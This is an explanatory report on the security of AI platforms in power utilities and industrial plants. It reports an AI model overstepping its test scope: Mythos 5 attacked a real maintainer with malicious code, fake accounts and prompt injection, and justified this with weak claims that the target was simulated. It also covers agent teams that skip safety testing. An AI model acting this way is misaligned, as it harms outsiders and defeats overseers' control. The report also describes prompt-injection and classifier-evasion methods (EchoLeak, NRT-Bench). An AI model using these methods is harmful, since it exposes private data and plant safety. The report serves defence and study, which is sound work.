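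The email would sit in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a business question. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*, Copilot would then retrieve the email along with the relevant company material, follow the attacker's instructions and place private data in a link or an image address. An image address would be enough to send the data to the attacker's server because the program displaying the answer fetches images automatically.

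Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions and a filter to remove suspicious links, but the attack got past both. The attacker could avoid the classifier by wording the email as if it were addressed to a person.

Copilot's access permissions did not prevent the attack. The employee was allowed to read the files, so Copilot correctly retrieved them, but nothing then kept them separate from the outsider's email. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' objection that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. A platform could check every user's access rights correctly and still have this flaw.

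EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that exposed data to possible theft, had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's disclosure stated that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, as SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports, and the company said no customers were affected. Copilot is an office assistant and had no connection to plant equipment, but many utilities keep copies of engineering files in the kind of office storage it searches.

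### Attacks on current models

Models have become much more capable since EchoLeak, but their resistance to injection has improved less. *INFUSE* (October 2026) ran 41,824 attacks against 19 models, using 40 long tasks and 56 attack scenarios, and a substantial fraction of the attacks worked. Greater capability alone didn't make a model more resistant. Models rarely refused an injected instruction openly, so a user might see no sign of an attack. The most effective single defence was to give the model stricter instructions about untrusted text, though this affected some models' usefulness more than others'.

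*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, June 2026) is the closest test to a control room. Teams of five language-model agents operated a simulated nuclear plant as senior operator, reactor operator, turbine operator, field operator and safety adviser. An attacker had no access to the controls and could only send messages, for example while posing as a regulator, a maintenance manager or a vendor. Fixed rules graded every attempted action, blocked forbidden ones and sent the more serious ones to a simulated human approver.

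Four leading models each received the same 149 recorded attack sessions of up to ten messages. Depending on the model, 8.7% to 12.1% of the sessions (13 to 18 of them) ended with the plant losing a critical safety function. No session succeeded against all four models, but about a third succeeded against at least one. A utility that replaced one of these models with another would mostly change which attacks it was vulnerable to.

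Adding guardrails or a safety adviser could protect one model but make another easier to attack, so a utility would have to test its defences with the exact model it uses and retest them after every model update. The attack rates are hard to apply elsewhere. An attacker who adapted to each model, instead of replaying recorded messages, would probably succeed more often. But the plant was a simplified text simulation, and a real reactor has automatic protection that trips regardless of what anyone says.

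### Tests on grid studies

When no attacker is involved, current models do well on some planning work. *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, November 2026) reports on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 planning new generation and storage for grids in New York, the central United States, South Africa, Mexico and Brazil. Each model worked through ten scenarios both as a single agent and as a team, for 40 runs in total. The agents set limits on what could be built, an optimisation program worked out the investments and hourly operation, and another program checked the effect on representative local lines. The agents then revised their proposals. All 40 runs produced a plan that passed the physical checks and stayed within a fixed limit on carbon emissions.

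This success was probably only partly due to the agents. They started from a default design that put almost no constraints on the optimiser, and the software kept the cheapest plan that had passed, regardless of what the agents proposed last. The four plans' annual costs were within 0.3% of each other in every scenario, and identical to the nearest thousand dollars in both Brazilian scenarios.

A plan can also pass the checks without being one that experts would choose. The agents' plans for Brazil in 2035 had 120 GW of wind power, while the country's published plan has about 50 GW. The plans use partly different assumptions, so the gap isn't necessarily a mistake, but a planner would want to know the reason for it. The division of work is still a good model for an integrated platform, because the agents could propose anything but could not change the tests.

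Less constrained agents made errors that an engineer would be unlikely to make. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (September 2026) tested four agents on three planning tasks, and all of them did well overall. But the agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which needed the fewest steps, missed a critical contingency. In one task, agents also ranked cost above feasibility because the prompt mentioned cost first. Feasibility is far more important than cost because in an infeasible case, no generator schedule keeps the grid within its limits, which can mean a blackout.

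One successful demonstration is weak evidence of reliability, because developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (June 2026), a benchmark on grid stability, ran each model ten times with the same inputs. The runs that finished took different steps but identified the same device as the one needed to keep the grid stable after a particular fault.

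An agent can also reach a correct final answer through poor work. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark in which agents searched a 39-bus grid for dangerous pairs of outages while a hidden program recalculated their results. The agents differed in whether they found the worst pairs, whether they wasted simulations on repeated checks, and whether they backed their reports with evidence. *ADMITBench* (August 2026), a framework for judging industrial advice, also tests whether an agent completes a task separately from whether its advice is safe to follow. A utility needs both results before it uses an agent in the control room, but these studies come mostly from planning.

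### Harm without an outside attacker

An agent can also take harmful actions that nobody asked for. The best-documented recent case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. The test did not involve a power grid, plant or other infrastructure.

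Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with a prompt injection. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI (2026) states in its October account that the attack caused no real-world harm.

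Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run in a simulation to find out what would have stopped the model. They added up to 16 pieces of information to its notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With enough of them, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample when it resumed the task. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

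Mythos 5 often justified its attack by claiming, on weak evidence, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many real developers keep in their projects.

The researchers also tested eight models on 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are hard to interpret because those models more often recognised that their conduct was being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network.

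An agent that sorts alarms has much less reason to attack anyone than one whose task is hacking, so these rates don't carry over to a utility. The mistake about what was real is more worrying. An integrated platform includes both a digital twin and a connection to the real plant, and an agent may reach them through similar tools. An agent that wrongly concludes it is working on the twin could send the plant a real command as an experiment. The software should therefore keep study tools and live tools under separate permissions, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent knowing which system it is using.

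The same investigation gives a reason to trust such limits, because barriers outside the models sometimes stopped attacks that the models' own restraint would not have stopped. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, they mostly cited practical barriers, such as a blocked network connection or a failed attempt to create an account.

### When each agent does only its own part

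A utility may use a team of agents, as EPRI's Raphson does for grid studies. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) found that such teams can behave less safely than a single agent using the same model. The study tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on tasks from medicine, news and consulting, not infrastructure.

In the medical task, agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Meeting both requirements was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

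The team had one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's detection rate for sepsis cases was about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two less capable models. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A good score for one agent, or for a team on another task, is therefore weak evidence of how a new team will behave.

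Much of the medical gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a shared problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software or to fix a danger they had found. Together, testing, finding and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap. Similarly, in a grid study, a protection agent and a contingency agent could each finish their part correctly while neither checks whether the new relay settings are safe during the outages under study.

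Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system. That agent could change any file in the project, and a utility shouldn't give an agent that much control over plant settings. A human engineer could take the role instead, but would have to test the combined result and not just read the agents' reports.

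### Limiting what an agent can do

The most dependable safeguard is to give the agent few tools and make each one narrow. A tool that returns one transformer's oil temperature for chosen dates is safer than one that can run any database query. The limits below are suggestions for a typical utility.

| Tool | What a misled agent could do | Reasonable limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Historian | Collect data for someone to steal | Read only, for named measurements |
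| Power-flow program | Search for the most damaging outages | Planned studies only, with a second person approving wider searches |
| Work-order system | Cancel an inspection or send a crew to the wrong site | Drafts only, which a planner files |
| Email and web access | Send plant data outside | None, or internal addresses only |
| Switching commands | Cut off customers or damage equipment | No access |

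Each agent should also have its own identity, with credentials that expire when the task ends. The platform can then allow a request only if both the agent and the person it is working for have permission. For example, an engineer may be allowed to read relay settings while the agent that summarises suppliers' reports for that engineer is not. If the agent misbehaves, staff can disable it without locking the engineer out. Separate identities also make the logs easier to follow and limit what an attacker gains from a prompt injection, though they don't prevent one.

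A stronger protection is to keep untrusted text away from the agent that has tools. A model with no tools reads the supplier's report and fills in a short form with the date, the oil temperature and the condition of each fan. The agent sees only the form. An instruction hidden in the report can't reach the agent if every field accepts only a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. The form can still contain a false entry about a fan, so the utility has to check it like any other reading.

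Isolation works less well for open-ended jobs. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a February 2026 survey, warns that isolation may severely reduce an agent's usefulness on complex tasks. An agent helping with a repair, for example, may have to follow instructions from an outside document, such as a manufacturer's manual. For work like this, the utility can approve particular manuals in advance and keep the agent away from live equipment.

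Output filters vary a lot in strength. A filter that classifies text as dangerous or safe can miss new wording, as Microsoft's classifier did with EchoLeak, and *INFUSE* found that safety classifiers built for chat worked poorly on instructions hidden in an agent's working material. A filter that removes every external link and image from an answer doesn't depend on classifying text, and would have blocked the route EchoLeak used to send data out. Monitoring the model's written reasoning is useful but can also fail. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that when a model convinces itself that its target is simulated, a monitor reading that reasoning may accept the justification.

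How well human approval works depends on what operators see and how often they are asked. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki) shows a prototype alarm assistant from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US energy laboratory. The assistant asks the operator to answer yes or no to each recommendation, such as rerunning a power-flow study or changing the output of generators. Wrongly approving the study wastes a few minutes, but wrongly approving the generator change could make an emergency worse, so the two requests should look different on the screen. For the generator change, the operator should see the exact command and the measurements behind it, and confirm it in a separate step.

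Human approval also becomes a weaker safeguard when an agent asks for it too often. An agent that asks 200 times in a 12-hour shift interrupts the operator every 3.6 minutes on average, and because people tend to trust automation, the operator is even less likely to check each request carefully. It is better to remove the tools that need constant approval and save the operator's attention for a few important decisions. Physical checks on commands can back up the operator, and *SiLR* (2026) tests such checks outside the model, including under prompt injection.

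### Safety decisions and advice

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology (OT). Their main reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that language models hallucinate. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control when no human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice them.

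The guidance still looks right a year later, although models have become much more capable. Manipulation and misconduct now seem stronger reasons for it than hallucination. Better models make fewer plain mistakes, but in the 2026 tests they weren't reliably harder to deceive, and several took actions outside their task. The simulated nuclear plant also lost a safety function in roughly one attack session in ten, and safety decisions need a far lower failure rate than that.

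The case for limited advisory use is still strong. Besides sorting alarms, an assistant could find the right emergency procedure, prepare outage studies, draft work orders and search manuals. An error in these tasks usually does little harm if a person or a conventional program checks the result before anyone acts on it.

Beyond advice, Kroposki's outlook includes more automation, "especially in emergency condition". Operators need the most help in an emergency, but that is also when communication links fail, readings go missing and staff have the least time to question a recommendation. Conventional automation with fixed, tested rules is a better choice for actions that can't wait for a person.

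Whether an assistant's answer is advice or a safety decision depends on how people use it. If a repair crew asks the assistant whether a power line is dead and touches the line because the answer is yes, the assistant has in effect made a safety decision, even though it has no write access. The crew should still test the line for voltage and earth it before starting work.

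## Network links between the platform and the plant

Leaving switching commands out of an AI agent's tools prevents the agent from sending them, but it doesn't restrict an intruder who takes over the server the agent runs on. The intruder can use any connection the server has, so whether they can open a circuit breaker depends on the network link between the platform and the plant.

The main defence is segmentation, which means dividing a network into parts and allowing only necessary traffic between them. The barrier between plant and office levels in the Purdue model is one example. The owner of an integrated platform has to decide what may cross that barrier and in which direction.

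### Four kinds of connection

The last column of the table lists what the operator gives up by not choosing a more open link.

| Connection | What crosses, and which way | What an intruder in the platform could reach | What the operator gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-way export | Readings and alarms go from the plant to the platform | The exported copies | Live queries, remote support and remote control |
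| Broker in a buffer network | The plant sends data to the broker, and the platform collects it there | The broker, and the plant if a weakness in the broker opens a way in | Direct contact with equipment, and any data the plant hasn't sent |
| Remote read access | Requests go in and readings come out | Every device on the link, including its settings if nothing blocks write commands | Changing settings from the platform |
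| Write access | Requests and commands go in, and readings and confirmations come out | All equipment that accepts the platform's commands | Nothing, but the intruder gains the same control |

Each of the four links is enough for the platform to forecast the hot transformer's temperature, update its digital twin and draft its maintenance plan. Only write access lets the platform start the standby fan by itself. Most of what vendors currently offer therefore needs data from the plant but doesn't need to send commands to it.

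In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners prefer one-way export or a broker, so that the AI system does not become "a persistent attack path into OT". If the platform fetches the data, the plant has to keep a network port open for the platform's requests, and anyone who reaches that port can try to break in. If the plant pushes the data out, its firewall can block every connection that starts outside.

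### One-way export and data diodes

An ordinary outgoing connection carries some traffic back, because most networks use TCP, a protocol in which the receiver confirms what has arrived. An intruder in the platform could send a malformed confirmation that might exploit a flaw in the plant's sending program. A technician could also open the firewall by mistake.

A data diode physically removes the return path. OT Security Notes (2026) describes a transmitter on the plant side that sends light through an optical fibre to a receiver on the far side, with no return fibre. TCP can't work across this one-way link, so a program on the plant side receives the historian's data over TCP and sends it through the fibre by a simpler method. A program on the far side then starts a new TCP connection to the platform.

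The receiver can't request a lost reading again. A thermometer that reports every four seconds produces 21,600 readings a day, so a loss rate of 0.1% leaves about 22 gaps. If the transmitter sends every reading twice and the losses are independent, the expected number of gaps falls to 21,600 × 0.001² ≈ 0.02 a day, or one in about 46 days. Real losses often come in bursts, so spacing the copies out helps. Numbering the readings lets the platform detect gaps.

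The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the work on *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which it released in January with ASD's ACSC (2026) and other agencies. The principles warn that a diode guarantees only the direction of the data. It doesn't check whether a reading is true and can't protect the reading once it has left the plant. The principles also advise against installing two diodes in opposite directions with software to coordinate them, because this recreates a two-way link.

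### Advice that a person carries back

Suppose an intruder has taken over the platform, which receives the transformer's readings through a diode. The intruder can't switch anything in the substation but can change the recommendation on the operator's screen from lowering the load limit to raising it. If the operator believes it and types the new limit into SCADA, the diode and the firewall won't block the command, because it comes from an authorised person at the usual desk.

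Bad advice can also reach a plant in a file, as when an engineer carries incorrect relay settings from a planning study to a substation on a memory stick. CISA and its US partners treat removable media as an important way into isolated plants and want staff to verify a file's digital signature before using it, although a file with a valid signature can still contain the wrong settings.

One-way export is still worth having because operators act on bad advice one decision at a time and sometimes reject it, whereas a program with write access could send a hundred commands in a second. The control room should also keep its own SCADA display, so that operators can compare the platform's advice with readings that an intruder in the platform hasn't altered.

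### Buffer networks and jump hosts

A buffer network, called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), sits between the plant and the office so that neither connects directly to the other. In the design that NCSC recommends, the plant copies its historian through a one-way link to a second historian in the DMZ, and office systems query the copy. A platform can then search five years of readings without sending any messages to the plant. An intruder could steal the copied data but couldn't use the link to reach the original historian.

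This design recovers most of what one-way export loses, as long as the copy is recent enough. A one-minute delay does not affect a forecast of whether a transformer will fail this month. It would be far too long for clearing an electrical fault, but relays in the substation do that locally.

Some files have to enter the plant, such as software updates and retrained versions of any AI model that runs on plant equipment. A broker can hold each file until staff have checked it, and the plant can then collect it. These checks can catch known malware or a missing signature, but they are unlikely to catch a poisoned model, because its file looks like any other.

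People working on plant equipment from outside connect through a jump host, a closely guarded computer in the DMZ. They log in to that computer and work from it, so their own laptops never join the plant network. A jump host can require a second proof of identity even when the controller behind it doesn't support passwords. CISA and its partners want new AI connections to use the operator's existing DMZ or jump host, because each extra route also has to be guarded.

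### When a read-only link can write

A platform that only collects readings may still have a link that can carry commands. Modbus, an industrial protocol from 1979 that is still common, puts a code near the start of each message. Code 3 reads stored values, and code 6 changes one. The basic protocol can't check who sent a message, so anyone who can send a Modbus controller a read request can usually send it a write command as well.

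A firewall between the platform and the plant can read the code in each message and block every message that would change something. The NCSC recommends this kind of inspection for telling read commands from write commands. The firewall has to parse the protocol and decrypt any encrypted traffic, and decrypting traffic makes it a valuable target. Some newer controllers can enforce separate read and write permissions for each data point.

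Because extra traffic can slow old controllers down, the platform should read from a historian wherever it can, and leave the controllers alone.

The NCSC advises operators not to give monitoring and analytics systems any direct control of plant equipment. An operator that still wants automatic action could start with a link that can turn on one cooling fan and do nothing else, as the experiment at Purdue's research reactor did.

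### Zero trust in a plant

Segmentation alone does little to stop an intruder who is already inside a segment. Under zero trust, no person or device gets access just for being on the network. The system checks each request against the requester's identity, the circumstances and the risk, and its designers assume that somebody has already broken in.

On 29 April 2026, CISA published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State. The guidance is written mainly for government bodies, though any operator can use it. It rejects a blanket transfer of office methods to plants as "neither reasonable nor feasible". The table lists the main conflicts.

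| Office method | Problem in a plant | What the guidance suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scan the network to find every device | A scan can knock an old controller offline | Listen to existing traffic |
| Install security patches quickly | Patching may mean stopping the process | Patch in planned outages and isolate weak devices until then |
| Encrypt all traffic | Encryption can delay messages, and an expired certificate could halt them | Put signatures first, and encrypt what enters or leaves the control network |
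| Require a personal login with a second factor everywhere | Old devices can't support it, and a lockout in an emergency is dangerous | Check identity at the jump host and keep audited emergency accounts |
| Run security software that reports to its vendor's cloud | Many controllers can't run it, and isolated plants have no connection to the cloud | Watch network traffic and deliver updates through a server in the DMZ |
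| Disconnect a suspect machine at once | The process may stop or become unsafe | Agree in advance with engineers what staff may disconnect |

Some identity checks are too slow for messages between substation devices. The international standard for substation communication allows about 3 milliseconds for the most urgent messages that tell a breaker to open. If each message first had to wait 20 milliseconds for an identity server, the check alone would take almost seven times as long as the standard allows. It makes more sense to check identity where people and outside systems enter the network, and to let each relay communicate only with the few devices it needs.

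The guidance also tells operators to keep plant accounts separate from office accounts. A platform makes this harder because its users want a single login. If that login also works in the control network, an intruder with one stolen office password can get past the barriers between the office and control networks. Emergency accounts are another weak point because they are designed to bypass normal checks. NCSC wants any attempt to use one to trigger the security team's most serious alarm.

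Neither document measures how much its advice reduces successful attacks. Their reasoning is sound, but the best evidence on how links fail comes from incidents. No integrated AI platform caused either of the two incidents below.

### Colonial Pipeline

In May 2021, criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. They got in through an old VPN account that needed only a password, then stole data, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. Colonial paid about $4.4 million.

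There is no public evidence that the attackers reached the computers controlling the pipeline. The company itself shut the pipeline down on 7 May, within about an hour of finding the ransom note. Joseph Blount, then its chief executive, told a Senate committee that the aim was to stop the malware from spreading to the control network. Press reports also said that the company was worried it would not be able to bill customers. The company restarted the pipeline on 12 May, by which time thousands of filling stations had run out of fuel.

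A data diode would have made it very hard for the malware to enter the control network through that link, and might have given Colonial enough confidence to keep pumping, but it wouldn't have helped with billing. A pipeline that depends on an office system for its orders or invoices can stop when that system does, even if no attacker can cross between the networks. The same could happen to a utility that can't plan the next day's operations without the platform.

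Colonial also shows why operators should plan in advance how to disconnect. NCSC points out that the owner of a poorly divided network may have to cut every outside connection, while the owner of a well-divided one can cut only the affected service. Data diodes can often stay in use during an attack, so the operator can still send readings out. In 2022, the US pipeline safety regulator proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million against Colonial, partly because the company had not prepared properly for a manual shutdown and restart.

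### The attacks in Poland

In Poland, attackers reached plant equipment. On 29 December 2025, during snow and low temperatures, they attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturer. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, published the official account, *Energy Sector Incident Report*, a month later.

Each farm's firewall also served as its VPN gateway and accepted logins from the internet without a second factor. After taking control of these devices, the attackers found that much of the equipment behind them still had default passwords. They loaded corrupted software onto some substation controllers, which then restarted endlessly, and deleted files from others. At two sites they also disabled protection relays. They reset the converters that link older equipment to the network and gave them unreachable addresses, which slowed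 repairs.

The farms kept generating electricity because the equipment on site could run without the link, but the distribution companies could no longer monitor or control them remotely. Poland's transmission operator saw no effect on grid stability. According to CERT Polska, even losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid at the time.

The larger heat and power plant supplies nearly half a million customers. It had jump hosts, but some accounts on its VPN gateway stored the jump host's login details, so the attackers could get through without another password. They then used the company's central account system to send a file-destroying program to its computers. Security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped the program on more than 100 machines.

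Investigators took more than three months to explain an attack on a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traced the attack to a wind farm. The wind farm and the plant both had devices on a private mobile network that a distribution company used to communicate with its sites. Owners tend to trust these networks because they don't use the public internet.

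The attackers went from the wind farm's firewall to its mobile router, and from there into the private network. They scanned it and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. This controller was also connected to the plant's internal network. After studying that network for a week, they stopped several other controllers and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down.

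Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, starting while the attackers were still in the network. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The company first blamed a contractor's mistake, because maintenance was under way at the time.

The distribution company required its control system to communicate with the wind farm over a simple serial connection, which makes it harder for an intruder to reach the company's own network. But it had set no rules for the router's administration page, which the attackers could reach from the farm's firewall. The private network also let any device contact any other, although the wind farm had no need to contact a heat plant. CERT Polska found that this set-up is common in Poland and now advises plants to treat such networks as untrusted.

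An integrated platform that gathers readings from hundreds of sites could create the same problem. If all the sites can contact each other over one shared network, an attacker can use the least protected site to reach the rest. Each site should be able to send data only to the collection point.

Analysts still disagree about who carried out the attacks. CERT Polska links them to Static Tundra, a group associated with Russia's Federal Security Service. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Dragos and the security company ESET attributed them, with moderate confidence, to a different group. CERT Polska also thinks a language model probably wrote part of the file-destroying program used against the manufacturer.

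### The case for more connection

Operators have good reasons to want these links. Many substations and wind farms have no staff on site, and the only engineer who knows a particular turbine may work for its manufacturer in another country. If a remote engineer can fix a fault in 20 minutes and a technician would need four hours to drive there, cutting the link means a longer outage, more driving and more work near dangerous equipment.

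Faster fault detection is not a strong argument for opening the plant to incoming traffic, because a platform can detect that a transformer is seven degrees too hot from exported readings alone. The NCSC accepts that real-time analytics, predictive maintenance and remote support bring significant benefits, but it gives no figures. To estimate the benefit, an operator could run a platform on one-way data for a year and record which faults it would have fixed sooner if the platform had more access.

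Remote support needs a connection to the plant, but rarely a permanent one. With four two-hour sessions in a 30-day month, the link would be open for 8 of 720 hours and closed about 99% of the time. The risk falls by less than 99% because an intruder on the engineer's laptop can wait for the next session. Still, the attackers in Poland spent more than a week moving through the private network and the smaller heat plant before they did any damage, and a link that was usually closed would have made this much harder.

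Outgoing connections can also improve security. When the attackers reset devices in Poland, they erased many of the logs that investigators needed. If the devices had been sending their logs to a separate server, much of that evidence would have survived, and someone might have noticed the intruders before 29 December.

For a platform that only gives advice, the sensible starting point is one-way data export to a historian in the DMZ, with a separate link for remote support that staff open when needed. NCSC wants operators to document the purpose of each new connection, the harm a break-in could cause and which senior person accepts the risk. A vendor that asks for permanent access to the plant should have to name the function that needs it and explain why exported data isn't enough.

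## Dependence on shared vendors, clouds and models

One-way export keeps an intruder in the platform away from plant equipment, but the platform can still go down. A utility typically buys the platform from a vendor, which may run it in a cloud company's data centre and build the platform's assistant on another company's language model. Any of these three companies can fail, and each probably serves many other utilities.

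### Ten utilities and one shared service

Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one fault disables several systems that they expected to fail separately. Suppose ten utilities each lose their planning tool 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the failures are independent, the share of time when all ten are down is:

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

Over the whole age of the universe, that adds up to about four thousandths of a second.

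Now suppose a tenth of each utility's failures come from one cloud service that all ten use. Whenever the service is down, so are all ten tools, which happens at least this often:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the time, or 0.001 × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.8 hours a year

A utility can't tell from its own records whether it shares its failures with other utilities, because the records show 88 hours of downtime either way. Better servers won't solve the problem, because they reduce only the failures it doesn't share.

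Simultaneous failures are worse than isolated ones because they limit how much utilities can help each other. Utilities lend each other repair crews and sell each other power. They could also run a study for a neighbour whose software had failed, but not if their own software was down too. *Suspected cyber incident at CUSI disrupts utility bill payments* (Topping, 2026) describes a mild case from October, when trouble at one software company interrupted bill payments at utilities in Texas, Illinois, California and Colorado, and some customers went back to cash and cheques.

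Utilities that share a model can also make the same error at once, even while every system is running. Suppose each of the ten misjudges tomorrow's peak demand by about 250 MW. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically off by √10 × 250 ≈ 790 MW. If all ten use the same forecasting model and it underestimates demand during a heat wave by 250 MW for each of them, the total is off by 2,500 MW, and no neighbour has power to spare. Stewart and colleagues list a related danger, in which AI systems all respond the same way at once and destabilise the grid's voltage or frequency.

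### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a small file of new instructions for detecting attacks. The file made the software look for a 21st value where only 20 existed, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had already failed.

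Recovery took far longer because many machines crashed each time they started, before they could download a fix. Technicians often had to delete the file by hand on each computer. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 computers would take 250 hours of work, not counting travel to unstaffed sites. Ten days after the outage, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the affected software was back online.

Hospitals postponed operations, emergency call centres in several US states had trouble, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. The update isn't known to have caused any power cuts, but within minutes it reached customers in unrelated industries through a security product they had bought.

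### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

The Microsoft outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 lasted about 24 hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers of Exchange Online, the company's email service. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat program had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. The service should have handled these conditions, but the defect made servers freeze under the load.

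The service then automatically moved the traffic to other servers, and safeguards that should have kept the problem within one region failed. At the worst point, more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding, as Spiker reports in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (2026). If 100 servers each run at 70% of capacity and 30 of them stop, the other 70 have to run at 100% to carry the same load. Overloaded power lines can spread a blackout in much the same way. The faulty update had run worldwide for over three months without trouble. Microsoft's tests missed the defect because its laboratories used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines.

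During a Microsoft outage, British police could not receive crime reports online, a judge in Manchester sent a jury home, and pharmacies warned of delays, according to KSL's *Microsoft outage shows the risks of relying on a single technology* (2026). Press accounts don't name any power or water utility affected by the outage. Microsoft restored services gradually, and email queues were close to normal by Friday morning in the United States.

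The list of affected products should still worry a utility. It includes the Copilot assistant, Teams, the Defender security software, and Fabric and Power BI, which companies use to store and analyse data. A utility that relied on Microsoft for all of these could have lost its AI assistant, staff chat and security alerts on the same afternoon.

Internal memos show that the outage was hard to diagnose. According to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026), responders exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats, and the data they needed was scattered over several tracking systems. One executive said the failed component had used up "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". A service that is down for 24 hours once in ten years is still available 99.97% of the time. A vendor could meet a contract guaranteeing that figure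 even if the outage fell on the hottest day of the decade.

### Losing a planning tool and losing control

Many organisations kept working through the Microsoft outage. ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026) reports that Baltimore's city services ran normally while its email was delayed, and that a Toronto hospital network lost some email but patient care was not affected. Email is important to both, but neither needs it to supply water or run ventilators.

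Stewart and colleagues make a similar distinction for utilities. If fault-location software is unavailable, staff can probably locate faults by hand. But if the outage management system fails, customers may wait longer for power, because that system tracks who has lost supply and which crew is on the way. The table extends the comparison to other functions, with effects that would be typical of an electric utility.

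| What stops | After an hour | After several days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing or document assistant | Staff work more slowly | Applications and reports are late |
| Transformer failure forecasts | Little changes | Crews inspect by the calendar and may miss a failing unit |
| Fault location | Crews patrol the line to find the fault | Every repair takes longer |
| Outage management system | Dispatchers use phones and paper | Long waits for customers, especially after a storm |
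| SCADA | Operators can't see or switch remote equipment, though local relays still clear faults | The utility needs staff at its main substations |

Only the last row describes a loss of control, such as the one the Polish distribution companies suffered in December 2025. An integrated platform that only gives advice belongs in the upper rows.

An outage in a planning tool can be urgent when a deadline is close. If a utility has to submit tomorrow's generation schedule by noon and the platform fails at 11, staff have an hour to produce one some other way. Outages also become harder to handle as staff come to rely on the tool, because a utility that has let its planners go can't easily return to planning by hand.

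### The argument of "Load-Bearing"

In *Load-Bearing*, which the Carnegie Endowment published on 3 December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues expect reliance on shared vendors, clouds and models to grow. They compare AI to the internet connections that utilities began adding in the 1990s, which created cyber threats the utilities have struggled with ever since. In January 2024 they had warned about how much society had entrusted to a handful of cloud companies, and they think several large outages since then have confirmed the warning. AI adds to this concentration because most of the investment in it comes from a few companies. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in when it fails.

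They recommend that federal and state governments, companies and non-governmental bodies start now to apply established practices for bringing new technology safely into critical systems. They think reversing course later will be difficult and prohibitively expensive, whereas the current wave of investment can pay for making AI more resilient.

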